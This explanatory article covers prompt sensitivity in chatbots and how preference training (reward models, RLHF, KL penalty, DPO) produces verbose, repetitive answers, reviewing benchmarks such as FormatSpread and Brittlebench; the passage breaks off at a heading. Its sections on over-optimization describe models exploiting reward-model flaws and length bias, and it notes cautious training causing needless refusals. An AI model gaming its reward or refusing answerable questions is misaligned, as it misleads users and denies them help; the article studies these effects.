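# Why chatbot answers change with the wording of the question, and why preference training makes them long and repetitive

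## How chat models are trained, and what OpenAI reported at ChatGPT's launch

Chatbots are programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks that have learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Most people who use a chatbot for a while notice that its answers can change when they word the same question differently, and that the answers are often longer than necessary and full of expressions they have seen before.

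OpenAI acknowledged both faults when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its launch post listed five limitations (OpenAI, 2022). One was that ChatGPT's answers could change when a user slightly reworded a prompt (all the text a model receives before it answers, including the user's question) or tried the same prompt again. In OpenAI's example, the model responds to a question by saying it doesn't know the answer, but answers correctly after a slight rephrase. Another limitation was that the model was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases, such as the reminder that it is a language model trained by OpenAI. Early press coverage, such as The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, also reported both limitations.

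OpenAI gave two causes for the wordiness and the repeated phrases. Its trainers, the people who wrote example conversations and ranked the model's answers, "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". The company also blamed "well-known over-optimization issues". Over-optimization means training a model against an imperfect score for so long that its answers get worse even though the score keeps rising. OpenAI cited two papers by its own researchers: *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022).

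OpenAI gave no cause for the sensitivity to phrasing. The closest it came was in a different item on the list, where it wrote that training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could answer correctly. That may help explain why ChatGPT so readily said "I don't know", but it doesn't explain why rephrasing a question would change the response.

The wordiness had already appeared in InstructGPT, the model whose training methods ChatGPT took over. Eight months before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's mistakes. OpenAI later added a note at the top of the launch post that ChatGPT has evolved substantially. The post is therefore evidence about one model in 2022, and only tests on later models can show how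 much of it still holds.

### Tokens, sampling and the reworded prompt

Before a language model can process a text, software cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each has a number in a fixed vocabulary. From the sequence of tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary: how likely it is to come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a complete answer y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

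P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A model thus has a distribution of possible answers to a prompt, and the user sees one draw from it. The random choice among possible next tokens can produce different answers to the same prompt, and these differences are called sampling variation.

Developers can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens turn up more often; at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's answers can still differ between runs at temperature zero, although in principle they should be identical. Graphics processors carry out many additions in parallel and handle requests from several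 users in one batch, so the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding, can vary from run to run. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the software takes, and everything after that token may then differ as well.

A reworded question is a different input to the model. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" mean the same thing to a person, but the software converts them into different sequences of numbers, and the model computes a separate distribution from each. Training brings the two distributions close together, because similar sentences tend to have similar continuations in the training text, but nothing in the calculation forces them to be equal. Leaving out a question mark or doubling a space also changes the input. The company that runs a chatbot usually places a system prompt, a set of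 standing instructions that the user does not see, before the user's question, and the software adds markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The same question typed into two products therefore becomes two different prompts, even if both products use the same model.

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's answers when the prompt's wording or layout changes but its meaning does not. OpenAI's launch post mentioned it alongside the changes seen when the same prompt is repeated, which are sampling variation, and users will find the two hard to tell apart. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time under one wording and 40 per cent under another, and otherwise replies that it does not know. Someone who tries each wording once will get two different outcomes in 52 per cent of cases, compared with 48 per cent for someone who tries the first wording twice.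 The wording has a real effect, but a single pair of answers would almost never reveal it. At temperature zero, however, a shift of the same size could change the answer every time.

### Measuring the two separately

Researchers separate the effect of wording from chance by repeating the question. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about cultural values, first asks a model a question ten times in the same wording. Each run uses a different random seed, the number that starts the random draws, and the study takes the standard deviation of the ten answers. It then sets the temperature to zero, asks the question in 30 wordings made from three tones and ten persona descriptions, and takes the standard deviation again. If a model refuses so often that fewer than two valid answers remain, the study leaves its sampling variation undefined,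 because a value of zero would make constant refusal look like perfect stability.

For tests with right and wrong answers, *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt sensitivity, divides the variance of correctness into three parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between wordings of the same question + variance between runs of the same wording

The division requires running every wording several times. The main results of *Brittlebench* use only two parts, questions and wordings, so any difference between runs is counted in the share for wordings. The paper therefore treats that share as an upper bound on the true effect of wording.

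How much the prompt, the model and chance each contribute to the variation in answers depends a good deal on the task. In December 2025 Haase and colleagues asked 12 models, among them GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to suggest uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten versions of the prompt and collected 100 answers from each model to each version, 12,000 in all. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5. The version of the prompt accounted for 36.4 per cent of the variance in originality, the choice of model for 40.9 per cent, and repeated draws from the same model with the same prompt for 10.6 per cent. The remaining 12.1 per cent arose because some versions suited some models better than others. For the number of ideas per answer, the prompt accounted for only 4.2 per cent of the variance, the model for 51.3 per cent and repeated draws for 33.7 per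 cent.

The 36.4 per cent is not a measure of prompt sensitivity, because only four of the ten versions were light edits of the basic prompt: a rephrasing, a formatting change, a new sentence order and some typing errors. Five others added something substantial, such as a sample answer, a creative persona or a warning against generic ideas, so the answers should differ. The researchers also chose the task because it allows many different answers, unlike a factual question. Their warning about method still applies to other tasks. An experimenter who takes one answer per prompt cannot tell whether a difference between two prompts comes from the prompts or from random sampling. In any experiment on wording, it is worth checking how many times the researchers ran each version, and at what temperature.

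### From pretraining to ranked answers

Training determines the distribution from which a chatbot's answers are sampled, and OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness to its training. The company trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection, so the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues is the best guide to the training steps.

Training starts with pretraining. The developer feeds a network a vast amount of text, mostly from the internet, and adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that comes next. The result, a base model, is good at continuing text but not especially good at answering questions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because many web pages continue that way. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a base model OpenAI introduced in 2020. ChatGPT came from a later series, GPT-3.5,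 which finished training in early 2022.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, further training on examples of the desired behaviour. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, some their own and others from OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce these answers. For ChatGPT, the trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model to help them. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue.

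Demonstrations are slow to write, and people generally find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so the third step uses comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs of a better and a worse answer, and a ranking of nine yields 36. For ChatGPT, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives to it and had trainers rank them.

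These judgements are noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Ouyang and colleagues call that rate quite high, and it matches the 73 per cent that Stiennon and colleagues had measured among OpenAI's own researchers on the narrower task of comparing summaries. Random disagreement does limited harm because it tends to cancel out over many thousands of pairs. But if most raters prefer longer answers regardless of content, which is known as length bias, that preference will remain in the data.

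### The reward model

People cannot rank every answer that a model produces in training, so developers use the ranked pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and replaced its final layer so that it produced a score instead of token probabilities.

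A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to preferences. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

When two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to choose either. If A leads by one point, they should choose it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. OpenAI set the zero point by giving the contractors' own demonstrations an average score of 0.

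The score predicts what raters would choose, so it measures truth or usefulness only as far as raters reward them. In the launch post, OpenAI acknowledged that there was "currently no source of truth" during this kind of training. The predictions are also often wrong. In a test for InstructGPT, reward models correctly predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6 per cent. The small gap suggests that the models had learned preferences that the contractors shared, and not just the quirks of a few people.

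### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The last step is to train the chat model itself further, using reinforcement learning. Researchers call the model the policy at this stage. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here it is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI used about 31,000 customer prompts for this, with no human labels. The reward model scores the answer as a whole, so the score doesn't directly show which sentence raised it.

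Training a chat model with ranked answers, a reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is one form of preference-based fine-tuning, which is further training on judgements of which answer is better. Lambert's book-length introduction, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as recent machine learning. Developers have since added other training stages, most importantly reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check, but preference judgements still shape how chatbots write.

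A policy that chased the score alone could drift into strange text that happens to score well. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting policy. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π₀. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

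The objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the ideal policy takes the starting probability of each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. To see why, solve this equation for r and put the result back into the objective. For a single prompt the objective then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is at its best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

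Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the starting policy gives a short answer to some question 90 per cent of the time and a long one 10 per cent of the time, and that the reward model scores the long answer half a point higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this is a mild preference, with raters choosing the long answer about 62 per cent of the time. With β at 0.5, the ideal policy gives the long answer 23 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so 94 per cent of the time, even though only the penalty for moving away from the starting policy has changed. Real training approaches the ideal policy without reaching it, but the arithmetic shows how a slight preference among raters can become a near-constant habit in a model. An answer that the starting policy would never give stays at zero probability whatever its score, because the factor multiplies the starting probability.

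Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO rearranges the solution to express an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can pursue the same objective by training the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

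The penalty limits overoptimisation but does not eliminate it. Gao and colleagues describe it as an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward model learns from a limited number of noisy rankings, so it will score some answers higher than they deserve, and training a policy to score highly tends to push it towards those answers.

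### The cases that follow

Nine cases illustrate these mechanisms, each chosen because it allows one step in the process to be examined fairly precisely. The cases on wording begin with FormatSpread, an experiment on the layout of test questions, because layout is about the smallest change one can make to a prompt without changing its meaning. Tests of rewording and typing errors on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 extend the evidence to recent models. Research on a model's internals looks for the point where the model starts to process two wordings differently, and medical and biological questions show what happens when an answer can be partly right but incomplete.

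The discussion of length and repetition starts with the two papers that OpenAI cited at the launch. An experiment that trained a model only to write longer answers then tests how much of the gain from RLHF comes from length. The history of public chatbot rankings shows that ordinary users and automatic judges also favor long answers. OpenAI's 2026 account of why its models kept mentioning goblins traces a repeated expression back to training. In the last case, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tried to shorten the answers of its programming tool, Claude Code, by adding a word limit to the system prompt. This case involves both excessive length and sensitivity to the wording of a prompt.

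## Changing only the format of a prompt: the FormatSpread experiment and the dispute over scoring

Before ChatGPT existed, researchers knew that a language model's accuracy could depend on parts of the prompt unrelated to the question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured this on GPT-3, the base model behind InstructGPT. They used few-shot prompts, which show the model a few solved examples before the real question. In one task, each example was a line from a film review followed by the word "Positive" or "Negative". The prompt ended with an unlabelled review, and a program checked which of the two words the model gave the higher probability. With four examples in the prompt, changing only their order raised the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54.3 per cent, little better than guessing, to 93.4 per cent.

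Zhao and colleagues traced the swings to three biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to repeat the most common label among the examples. Recency bias is a tendency to repeat labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, GPT-3 answered "Negative" nearly 90 per cent of the time. Common-token bias is a tendency to choose words that are common in the pretraining text. When GPT-3 sorted texts into 14 categories of equal size, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

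Usually these biases pushed all the probabilities in the same direction. Under one prompt, GPT-3 labelled far too many reviews positive, but raising the probability required for "Positive" from 50 to 68 per cent would have made it right 94 per cent of the time. The model could distinguish good reviews from bad ones, but the cut-off was too low.

To measure the model's bias, the researchers replaced the review with an input with no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50 per cent, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8 per cent and "Negative" 38.2. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. Suppose a real review gets 58 per cent for "Positive" and 42 for "Negative". Dividing by 61.8 and 38.2 gives 0.94 and 1.10, so the corrected answer is "Negative". This method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but it doesn't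 suit every task. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a test in which the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the two texts are identical, so the model favours "yes" and the supposedly neutral input adds a new bias.

### How FormatSpread works

Zhao's team wrote their alternative formats by hand. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) automated this with a program called FormatSpread, which they describe in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. The program starts from an existing test's prompt template, the fixed layout into which each question goes, and generates other layouts that a person would read the same way.

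A simple template might be "Passage: … Answer: …". FormatSpread can put a double colon, a dash, a tab or a line break after "Passage", write the word in capitals or lower case, and separate the two fields with a space, a comma, a semicolon or a pair of vertical bars. In multiple-choice questions it can also change the option labels from letters to numbers or Roman numerals, and put them in different kinds of brackets. It never replaces a word with a synonym, and its rules exclude the most unnatural combinations. For each task the researchers kept the same solved examples in the same order, so the effects that Zhao's team had found could not explain the differences.

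They took 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with instructions written by people. Nineteen were multiple-choice tasks and 34 asked the model to classify a text. The models were three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, two versions of the open model Falcon, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For each model and task, the researchers wanted to know the spread:

spread = accuracy under the best format − accuracy under the worst format

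Testing hundreds of formats on a thousand questions each would take hundreds of thousands of evaluations, so FormatSpread treats the search as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each format's possible accuracy, based on the right and wrong answers so far. In each round, the program draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats therefore get most of the questions, but those with little data are still tried occasionally. The program uses half its evaluations to find the best format, then searches for the worst by choosing the lowest draws, reusing the answers it already has. In a trial with 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, this method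 came within 1 percentage point of the true spread, while dividing the questions evenly among the formats came within 4.

### Where the 76 points came from

In the main experiment, Sclar and colleagues sampled ten formats per task and gave the models either one or five solved examples. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The widely cited figure of 76 points is the largest spread for LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters. In a wider search over 320 formats, with one solved example in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2.

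These maxima describe the worst task under the worst layout. The spread also grows as more formats are tested, because each one is another chance to find an extreme. On about 17 per cent of tasks, going from 10 to 20 formats should add at least 5 points. For someone who picks one layout and keeps it, the standard deviation is a better guide. Across 500 formats, the smallest LLaMA-2 had a median standard deviation of about 4 points, enough to change which of two similar models looks better.

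Some of the largest effects came from tiny edits. One task asks the model whether a passage contains a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 per cent. Random guessing among four labels would score 25 per cent, so a model that scores 4.3 per cent is probably making a systematic error, such as choosing one rare label nearly every time. That would be the kind of bias Zhao's team had described.

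The researchers found no general rule for choosing a good format. If one format beat another on one model, it also beat it on a second model only 56 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They also could not improve a format step by step. When they made two small edits in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three accuracy scores were in random order. The researchers could also tell which format a model had received from its internal activity, or hidden states, and later work tries to use these states to explain the effect of format.

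### Rewording the instruction

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording of the instruction instead of its layout. They had GPT-3.5 write more than 200 versions of the instruction for a typical task and removed the faulty ones by hand. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks with the remaining versions, in about 6.5 million runs. The main results come from 16 open models, and a smaller test covered OpenAI's models.

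Replacing the single word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28 per cent on average and raised that of a larger Flan-T5 by 46 per cent. On one task, an open model called T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another that meant the same. For 15 of 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found two wordings that produced model rankings closer to opposite than to identical.

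Chance accounts for some of this. Each wording was tested on only 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points, and anyone who searches some 200 wordings for opposed rankings will find a few by luck. But the differences across all the wordings were statistically significant on 21 of the 25 tasks. A stronger objection is that, for most of the tasks, a program marked the model's reply by comparing it with the expected answer character by character, a method the researchers themselves called "somewhat strict".

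### A correct answer marked wrong

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from this kind of marking. They object to two common methods, and an invented example shows how both can fail.

In one example, a model must choose the gas that plants take in for photosynthesis, and the options are A for carbon dioxide, B for oxygen, C for nitrogen and D for helium. The template requires a sentence that begins "I have chosen option". The model would reply "I have chosen carbon dioxide", which is correct. Under rigid answer matching, a program searches the reply for a fixed pattern, here the word "option" followed by a letter, and marks the answer wrong because the pattern is missing.

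Under log-likelihood scoring, the program picks from the permitted answers, here the four letters, without the model writing a reply. For each answer, it adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, and it takes the answer with the highest total as the model's choice. Because the template in the example requires a sentence, the model gives almost all the probability for the first token to the word "I". Perhaps 0.02 per cent is left for "B" and 0.01 per cent for "A". The program records B, and the question counts as a failure. A template that required a bare letter might have produced the right result from the same model.

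The FormatSpread results already showed signs of this problem. Sclar's team normally compared the probabilities of the permitted labels. When they checked the beginning of the model's written reply instead, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, partly because some layouts led models to write something other than a permitted answer. On the stereotype task, the ranking of the two layouts reversed. With written replies, the version with colons scored 61.2 per cent and the version without them 33.2. Which layout is better therefore depends on the scoring method.

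### What changed with a model as judge

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each benchmark. Four of the models were small open models and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The models always chose the most probable next token, which removes nearly all sampling variation. Gemini 2.0 Flash also served as the judge. It received each question with the reference answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the two answers matched.

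The clearest case was Gemma-2, an open model from Google, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Under log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the templates. With the model judge, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point and the average was 90 per cent. Gemma-2 had evidently been able to answer most of the questions under all 12 templates, but log-likelihood scoring had missed many of its correct answers.

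Rankings also became steadier. Hua's team ranked the four open models under each template and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of templates, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. On ARC-Challenge the average rose from 0.30 to 0.92. With only four models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.8, so an average of 0.92 means that the order hardly changed. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, the correlation was 0.96 even without a model judge. The conventional marking program there could recognise when two algebraic expressions were equal, so a well-designed program can evidently keep rankings steady too.

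This is strong evidence against taking the older numbers at face value. The standard deviation for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, also fell from 14.1 to 1.8 percentage points with the new marking. But Hua's team did not repeat FormatSpread or search for the worst possible layout. They used models tuned to follow instructions, whereas most of Sclar's were base models that continued a pattern of solved examples. How much of the 76-point gap would remain with better marking is therefore unknown.

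The improvement was also smaller on harder questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average rank correlation among the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Hua's team also report a correlation of 0.90 for this benchmark, but that figure includes the three commercial models, and a ranking is steadier when some models are clearly stronger than others.

### Steady averages, unsteady answers

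The data that Hua's team collected to support the challenge also provide the best test of it. One model answered 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and three students marked the answers. The last column of the table gives the share of questions that the model got either right every time or wrong every time.

| Benchmark | Type of question | Model | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
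|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Elementary science | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | Stories and film scripts | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six | | | 73% |

It is hard to accept Hua and colleagues' reading of these figures as proof that templates have "minimal impact" on correctness. On 27 per cent of the questions, and on 48 per cent of those from GPQA Diamond, at least one template turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. People marked these answers, so log-likelihood scoring and rigid matching cannot have caused these changes.

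An average can stay almost constant while this happens, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions and its answers to 860 never change. Each of the other 140, the same share as on ARC-Challenge, independently has a 50% chance of being right each time the template changes. The number of right answers among those 140 then has a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25), or about 6. That is 0.6 percentage points on the whole test, close to the 0.5 that Hua's team measured for Gemma-2. A standard deviation that small is therefore compatible with one answer in seven being unstable.

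The 27 per cent includes every question on which at least one of the 12 templates changed the outcome. The chance that a single rewording changes it is lower, and can be estimated from the published figures. If a question has one deviant template, two templates picked at random disagree on it one time in six, so the overall rate of disagreement must be at least 4.5 per cent. Fleiss' kappa, the agreement statistic in the same data, sets an upper limit of about 9 per cent. For GPQA Diamond the same reasoning gives about 8 to 16 per cent. A user who rewords a question once would therefore see a right answer become wrong, or a wrong one right, in roughly one case out of 11 to 22, and more often if the question is hard.

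These numbers have several limitations. Fifty questions per benchmark is a small sample, and each benchmark has results from only one model. The students agreed with each other less on NarrativeQA than on the other benchmarks, so uncertain marking may explain some of the changes. The MATH templates differed in their solved examples as well as their wording. The newest of the seven models dates from April 2025, so the data do not show how stronger models behave, which Brittlebench has since examined.

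Still, the two sides are largely measuring different things. Someone comparing models on a thousand questions needs a steady average, and with careful marking the average is much steadier than the early studies suggested. But the answer to a single question can change even when the average does not, which matters to a person who asks a chatbot only that question.

### The wording of the answer options

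Log-likelihood scoring remains common because it takes little compute and doesn't need a judge. But when the permitted answers are phrases instead of letters, the score also depends on how the test writer happened to word each option. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, isolated this effect by training models from scratch. One learned from English text, and another from the same text after a model had translated it into Spanish and back. The facts in the training data were the same and only the phrasing differed. Under log-likelihood scoring, the model trained on the original text still scored 2.3 percentage points higher on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, and 4.4 points higher on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a text.

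Their remedy, ParaEval, has another model write five paraphrases of every option, including the wrong ones, and gives each option the score of its most probable version. The two gaps shrank to 0.1 points and to 1.3 points in the other direction. In one question about a way to identify a mineral, the correct option, "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", had a log-likelihood of −28.9 and lost to "Weigh the mineral" at −11.6. Its paraphrase "Streak test", the usual name of the procedure, scored −10.6 and won. The paraphrase was about 90 million times as probable as the original wording.

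Paraphrasing could also expose lucky successes. In another question, the model correctly gave "They slow down" a higher score than "They speed up". When the options were reworded as "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", the wrong one scored slightly higher. ParaEval counts only the best phrasing, so it measures whether the model can pick out a fact in some form, not how reliably it does so in ordinary use. For four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, ParaEval reduced the gap between English and Spanish results by only 14 to 32 per cent, so phrasing explains only part of that gap. Janeiro and colleagues had not trained these models on matched texts, so much of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in what the models learned in each language.

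### Judges with their own prompts

A model judge avoids these problems, but it is also a language model with a prompt. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether a judge changes its verdict when its instructions are reworded. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two versions of the instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge also received one version a second time, unchanged. Subtracting a judge's agreement with itself on the repeated prompt from its agreement across the two wordings isolates the effect of the wording.

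Rewording the instructions lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points when the judges decided whether statements were true, and by 18.1 points when they rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Much of the larger drop comes from the five-point scale, because a judge can easily move to a neighbouring rating. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the drop shrank to 7.4 points. The drops were smaller when judges chose the more relevant of two passages or the better of two responses. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same company, the researchers could not establish that those drops were large enough to matter in practice. Their judges included no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions mean the same thing.

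Bellibatlu and colleagues present their work partly as a reply to Hua's team, who had used a model judge to remove one kind of prompt sensitivity without measuring the judge's own. Their objection only partly applies, because their judges had to decide whether a statement was true without a reference answer, while Hua's judge was given one and only had to compare. The verdicts of Hua's judge also closely matched the students' majority verdicts on most benchmarks, and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge barely changed the results. The 5.7 points therefore probably overstate the problem for tests with a known answer. A judge that rates the quality of a long reply usually has no reference answer, and its task is much closer to rating the coherence of summaries, where the wording of the instructions mattered most.

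## Rewording and typing errors in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

Researchers at Meta published *Brittlebench* in March 2026 and revised it in October. They tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both newer than any in Hua's study. They also tested six open-weight Llama and Qwen models, whose parameters anyone can download. Claude ran at temperature zero, and GPT-5 ran with minimal internal reasoning.

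The models answered multiple-choice questions from six established benchmarks. The best known is MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from elementary to professional level. The models could write out their reasoning first, but they had to put the letter of each answer between two markers so that a program could find it.

### Typing errors, padding and paraphrases

The researchers changed the prompts in four ways. At the word level, they introduced typing errors, left out short function words such as "of" and "to", merged or split words, or inserted extra spaces. They padded prompts with five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text. They augmented prompts with a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement. They also used GPT-4o to paraphrase prompts by replacing words with synonyms, changing the sentence structure or rewriting the question freely.

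The researchers counted a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained the information needed to find it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions altered with the four riskiest word-level changes. It found that 99.8 per cent passed and five failed. Some failures came from splitting a phrase such as "greater than", and others came from dropping a small word that linked two quantities. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94 per cent of cases.

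This is good evidence that the altered questions can still be answered, but few people make so many typing errors. At the default setting, every word has a 50 per cent chance of containing one. A misspelling can also replace one familiar token with several unusual fragments, so the model's input may change considerably even when a person can still read the question with little effort.

The table shows how the main changes affected accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks.

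| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 78.6% | 74.0% |
| Typing errors | −4.3 | −9.3 |
| Function words left out | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Runs of extra spaces | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| Words merged | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| Spaces around punctuation | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Quotation marks before and after | −1.9 | −0.8 |
| Spaces before and after | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Persona added | −1.0 | −4.0 |
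| Synonyms | −0.1 | −4.8 |
| New sentence structure | −0.4 | −5.7 |

The paper's summary figures use the most damaging change of each kind. By that measure, word-level errors lowered Claude's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, while paraphrasing lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7. Claude's largest drop came from extra spaces, not misspellings. Averaged over all six word-level changes, the drops were 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5.

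Paraphrasing barely changed Claude's results, which is encouraging, although the researchers point out that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. Every change except padding, even adding spaces around punctuation, lowered its score by at least 3.5 points. Because such different edits all led to losses, the cause may be something other than wording, such as a difference between the baseline run and the later ones. The losses also varied greatly between benchmarks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5's loss from paraphrasing runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Claude's gain of 1.5 points from blank spaces is another reason not to read much into small differences.

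The widely quoted drop of about 21 percentage points comes from the smallest Llama model, not from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5. That model's accuracy fell from 43.5 to 21.9 per cent when the prompt was put in quotation marks. Another prominent result, that a single change altered the ranking of models in 63 per cent of cases, covers only the six open-weight models. The ranking counts as altered even if only two models next to each other swap places, and two of the Llama models were less than two points apart before any change was made.

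Some failures occurred mainly because models copied damaged words from the question into their code, rather than because they misunderstood it. They wrote "numbe r" for "number", for instance, and the programs no longer ran. On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level changes cut the score of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters from 37.2 to 0.9 per cent.

### Dividing the variance

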